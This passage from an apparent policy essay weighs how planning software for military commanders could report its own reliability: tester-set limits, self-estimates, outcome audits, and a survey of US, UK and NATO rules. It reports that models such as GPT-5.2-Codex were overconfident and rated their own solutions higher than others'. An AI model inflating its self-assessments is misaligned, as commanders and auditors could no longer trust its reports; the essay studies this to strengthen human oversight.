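2. Someone outside the planning cell records the result, using a definition of success that the staff set beforehand.
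3. Auditors regularly compare estimates with results in each set of conditions.
4. If plans with an estimate of 85 percent succeed only 70 percent of the time, the display shows 70 in future. If the results are too poor or too few, the auditors narrow the conditions in which units may use the tool.
5. After a major change to the software, the auditors start a new record.

The table shows how much each design depends on the four premises.

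| Premise | Limits set by testers | Limits reported by the system | Reports audited against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability varies with conditions | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The commander cannot track the variation | Not needed. Someone, or a simple program, must be able to see which limit applies. | Needed | Needed |
| The system has information that tracks it | Not needed | Needed in full. The estimates must separate good plans from bad ones and be close to the true success rates. | Needed in part. The estimates must separate good plans from bad ones, but auditors can correct their level. |
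| Reporting it improves decisions | Not needed, but people must obey the limits | Needed | Needed |

Limits set by testers require the fewest assumptions about the system, but they work only if the testers foresaw the important conditions. Limits reported by the system itself can cover more situations, but they require the most trust in its estimates. Audits reduce the trust required, but they depend on having enough clear results from comparable operations.

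Audits can correct a planner's overconfidence, but they cannot make a poor planner useful. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures, so after correction most of them would presumably be close to its actual success rate of 35 percent. With a threshold of 75 percent, such a planner would hand nearly every problem back to the commander, who would avoid the losses but gain little from the software.

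Audits are also better at confirming large margins than small ones. A planner with a success rate of exactly 75 percent would succeed in at least 27 of 30 operations only about 4 percent of the time, so a record that good is fairly strong evidence of a higher rate. But showing that a planner with a true rate of 77 percent exceeds 75 percent would take more than 1,000 results. An army should therefore be wary of any plan whose estimate is only just above the threshold.

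The auditors should not rely on a model to judge its own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than those of other models. Gemini 3 Pro rated its own lower, but the models were overconfident in both cases, so having a different model judge the work would not be enough either.

The three designs can work together. Testers could set the outer limits, and audited estimates could guide decisions within them. Until there are enough results for an audit, a low estimate from the system could send a plan for extra checks, but a high one would not excuse it from any. Kaddour and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When they used the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, the average calibration error fell from 42 to 32 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The drawback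 is that some sound plans would face unnecessary checks.

### What official rules require

The main American rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires training and doctrine that ensure operators and commanders understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. Developers and the military services must test systems against opponents who adapt, and retest them after changes. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use.

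The directive requires the system to give operators clear feedback on its status. If the system cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Stopping or requesting input is a form of handing back control, but the directive does not require the system to estimate its own chance of success.

Most planning software would not have to meet even these requirements, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Software that only drafts courses of action for a commander would normally be outside it, but a planning function built into a weapon might fall under it, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as prioritizing targets.

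CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover software that directs drones on its own, but a planner that waits for a commander's approval would still be exempt.

The Defense Department's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and repeated in the directive, apply more broadly to the department's AI. They require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. AI capabilities must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing must cover those uses throughout the system's life. The department must also design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. This last principle comes closest to requiring a self-model, but designers could meet it with an outside monitor.

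The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and an annual review. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes another order, which requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implies that the department will reassess earlier restraints. The update may therefore loosen some requirements.

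The memorandum covers all AI that national security agencies adopt, including planners. It requires these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions". Someone therefore has to state those conditions, but the memorandum does not require the system to do so. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which fits the audited design well. It also orders a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI.

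British policy applies to planners more directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers all defense projects that include AI, and its foreword gives faster and more rigorous operational planning as an example. It requires staff who work with AI to have suitable qualifications and experience. The ministry has also given its teams a template for model cards, which typically describe a model's intended uses and limits. The ministry calls the policy an "ideal end state" in many ways, because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

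The UK Ministry of Defence requires the level of confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it. The officials who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. If uncertainty is considerable, for example because the situation is changing quickly, they must understand it and explain the risks to everyone involved. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, personnel may need to know when not to use a system and how it could fail. These duties fall on people, but a planning system's model of its own limits could help them fulfil these duties during an operation.

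NATO's principles on AI date from 2021 and were revised in 2024. As quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, they also place the duty on people, requiring appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility.

The U.S. military does not always follow its written guidance on AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project, and some of the projects were meant to improve tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, which are 2021 guidelines that lack the force of an instruction.

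Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without such monitoring, auditors would have no record of outcomes to compare with the system's estimates. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the positions by February 2026.
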